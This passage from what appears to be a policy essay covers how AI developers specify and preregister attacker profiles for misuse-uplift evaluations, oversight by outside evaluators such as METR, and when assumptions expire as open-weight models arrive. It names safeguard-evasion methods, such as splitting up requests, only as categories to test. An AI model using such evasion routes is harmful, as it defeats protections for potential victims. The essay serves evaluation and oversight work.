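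Secrecy can also make a published conclusion sound firmer than the evidence behind it. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the confidential version and calculated 1.97 from one indicator. The public statement was accurate, but it would have been more informative to say "about two".

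Most of an attacker specification poses no such difficulty. Criminals learn nothing useful from reading that an evaluator assumed two people with $5,000.

| Treatment | Parts of the record |
|---|---|
| Publish | The attacker's aim, skills, money, time and model access; what the control group had; the number of participants and successes; the result that would cause concern; every change, with its date and reason |
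| Publish once fixed | Ways around the safeguards; weaknesses that the test revealed in real software |
| Give only to outside evaluators | Prompts and workflows that worked; full transcripts; in biology, the steps where the model helped most |

The evaluator can still prove that the confidential part has not changed by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file before testing. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, and it will almost certainly differ if the file is edited. An outside evaluator who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

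### Fixing the specification before testing

Medical researchers and economists often register an analysis plan before they see any results, because people who choose their methods afterwards tend to choose ones that favour the result they want. Zhang proposes that AI developers likewise commit to a description of the attacker before seeing results.

An earlier invented example shows what can go wrong otherwise. The same model had an uplift ratio of 6 when the control group had textbooks and a search engine, but 1.5 when the group also had older models and an experienced colleague. A developer that tried both control groups could report only the 1.5 without saying anything false.

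Unlike a drug company, a developer testing for dangerous uplift usually hopes to find no effect, and a careless trial makes that result more likely. If a developer measures a real effect in three independent ways, each with an 80% chance of detecting it, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them will find nothing. The developer should therefore also register the number of participants, the main measure and the smallest effect that the trial must be able to detect.

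Zhang's scheme has four parts:

1. The developer's safety policy describes each attacker of concern using all six of his attributes.
2. The report that accompanies each new model explains how the tests took account of each attribute.
3. An independent body checks the policy whenever the descriptions change, and checks at each major release that the tests matched them.
4. A public registry records each description before the results are known, and later adds the results, so that readers can see which attackers nobody has tested.

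Zhang models the checks on ISO 9001, a widely used quality management standard in which outside auditors first review a company's documents and then its practice. He leaves out the standard's requirement for a new certificate every three years because each policy change or model release already leads to a check, so he expects no gap in which practice could drift. But the developer controls both of those events. If a rival publishes the weights of a powerful model, the developer's description of its attackers may become outdated without any new check. The scheme therefore also needs fixed review dates.

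Registering a specification doesn't make it stronger, since a developer can commit in advance to an unrealistically weak attacker. Registration also shouldn't stop evaluators from testing a method they discover partway through. They can mark the new test as unplanned and report it alongside the original. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their safety policies over time, and that outsiders could not easily tell this from reasonable adaptation without a log of the changes and the reasons for them.

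Developers also have a legal reason to stay vague. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety policy. A company that promises to test against a criminal with $5,000 and a month is easier to catch breaking its promise than one that promises "realistic" tests. Regulators could remove the advantage of being vague by requiring every developer to fill in the same fields.

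### What outside evaluators can check

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside tests as a way to confirm safety claims and guard against blind spots. Until recently, outside evaluators often needed the developer's permission to publish. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

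In October, Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

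Evaluators with this kind of access could check several things that readers cannot, if their agreement with the developer allows it:

- whether the developer wrote the specification before it saw the results
- whether it reported every run or only some
- whether it tested the version that customers received, with the safeguards it described
- whether the confidential evidence supports the published conclusion

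METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, shows how an evaluator can report on confidential evidence. METR had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each place where its conclusions depended on this material, so that readers would know what they were taking on trust.

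*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, September 2026) argued that METR could not do this job because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and METR has none. The criticism is largely right about enforcement, since an evaluator without such powers can't stop a release. But METR's comparison of the two versions of Anthropic's estimate shows that an evaluator can still expose a misleading summary.

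Access to the developer also reveals little about the attackers. METR's staff can confirm that Anthropic assumed a certain budget, but Anthropic's files may not show what criminals spend. To check the assumption, an evaluator needs police records, insurance claims or interviews with people who have negotiated ransoms.

### When the assumptions expire

The NHS authority had released lists like the one Spivack requested for years before it refused in 2019. If a new source of outside information had prompted the change, a dated record of that source would have been useful evidence. An AI evaluator should decide in advance which events will prompt a review of the specification.

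New outside data change what the attacker knows at the start. A large leak of passwords, for example, could make "no passwords" an unrealistic entry for the extortionists. Cheaper tools change what the budget buys. A task that once needed a specialist may come to cost a few dollars, as identifying people from phone locations did. A test run with the safeguards on becomes less relevant when someone publishes a way around them or releases an open-weight model that can do the same work.

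Evaluators can estimate when such an open-weight model will appear. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that in April 2026 DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leading models. The gap may vary by ability, so the evaluator assumes three months for general abilities and six to seven for cyberattacks.

Suppose the developer in the extortion example launches its model on 1 March 2027, when it is as good as any other closed model. If the gaps stay the same, an open-weight model will match its general abilities around 1 June and its cyber abilities between 1 September and 1 October. The assumption that the extortionists face safeguards therefore expires at different times for different parts of the crime. Writing convincing threats takes general ability, so the assumption needs a review in June for that part. The review for the break-in,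 which takes cyber ability, can probably wait until September.

If the developer's model is already two months behind the leaders at launch, both dates come two months earlier. The gaps are assumptions, and a single strong release could close one early. The evaluator should therefore review the entry by each date at the latest, and sooner if a capable open-weight model appears.

### The completed specification

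The evaluator can now put the whole specification on one page, and every entry is safe to publish. The prompts, the transcripts and the designs of the simulated networks go into a confidential annex.

| Field | Entry | Evidence | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A company pays, and the two can spend the money untraced | The evaluator's choice of case | 1 March 2028 |
| Victim | Any mid-sized company that seems able to pay | Assumption | 1 March 2028 |
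| Least that would suffice | Managers believe the group has damaging data, whether or not it does | Reactions of people playing the managers | After the trial |
| Knowledge of networks | Tier 2: can follow instructions but not plan an attack | Assumption; extra trials at tiers 1 and 4 show how much it matters | After the trial |
| Knowledge of extortion and hiding money | Tier 1: none | Assumption; police could say how typical this is | 1 March 2028 |
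| Skill with AI | Tier 3: can connect a model to other software but not retrain it | Assumption, based on how easy coding assistants are to use | 1 June 2027 |
| Judging answers | Can tell whether a step on the network worked, but not whether advice on avoiding arrest is sound | A test with correct and incorrect answers | After the trial |
| Starting point | Public information only, and no passwords | Assumption; an extra trial includes a bought login | 1 June 2027, or after a large leak |
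| Money | $5,000 | Zhang's tier 2, which rests mainly on terrorist plots | 1 March 2028 |
| Time | 100 hours each, over a month | Assumption; no good data on preparation | 1 March 2028 |
| Equipment | Two laptops and rented servers | Public prices | 1 September 2027 |
| Model access | A paid account with safeguards on | The developer's launch plan and the assumed open-weight gap | 1 June 2027 for threats and advice; 1 September 2027 for break-ins |
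| Attempts | Up to ten, for $2,000 | GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run on Zero Energy | 1 June 2027, or after a large price cut |
| Control groups | One with search, textbooks, free security software and older public models; one without AI | An independent person's week-long search for useful tools | 1 June 2027 |
| Methods that count | Stealing from a supplier, splitting up requests, identifying people in nameless data, letting the model negotiate | A security specialist's week of checks | When someone publishes a new method |
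| Who decides the launch conditions | The two extortionists | The developer can restrict a hosted model later | Before any release of the weights |
| Number of such groups | 100, plausibly 40 to 500 | A guess; police reports and banned accounts could narrow it | 1 June 2027 |

Many entries are still assumptions, and the table shows which ones. The evaluator should start with the number of groups, which affects the estimated harm most.

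On 1 June the evaluator tests the best open-weight model, without its safeguards, on writing threats and advising the extortionists. If it does as well as the hosted model, the model-access entry for those tasks changes to "own copy, no safeguards", and both the main group and the control group with AI receive the open-weight model. The hosted model's measured uplift will then probably fall, because the control group is more capable. The developer should publish both groups' success rates along with the uplift, since the uplift would have fallen even though companies were in more danger than in March.
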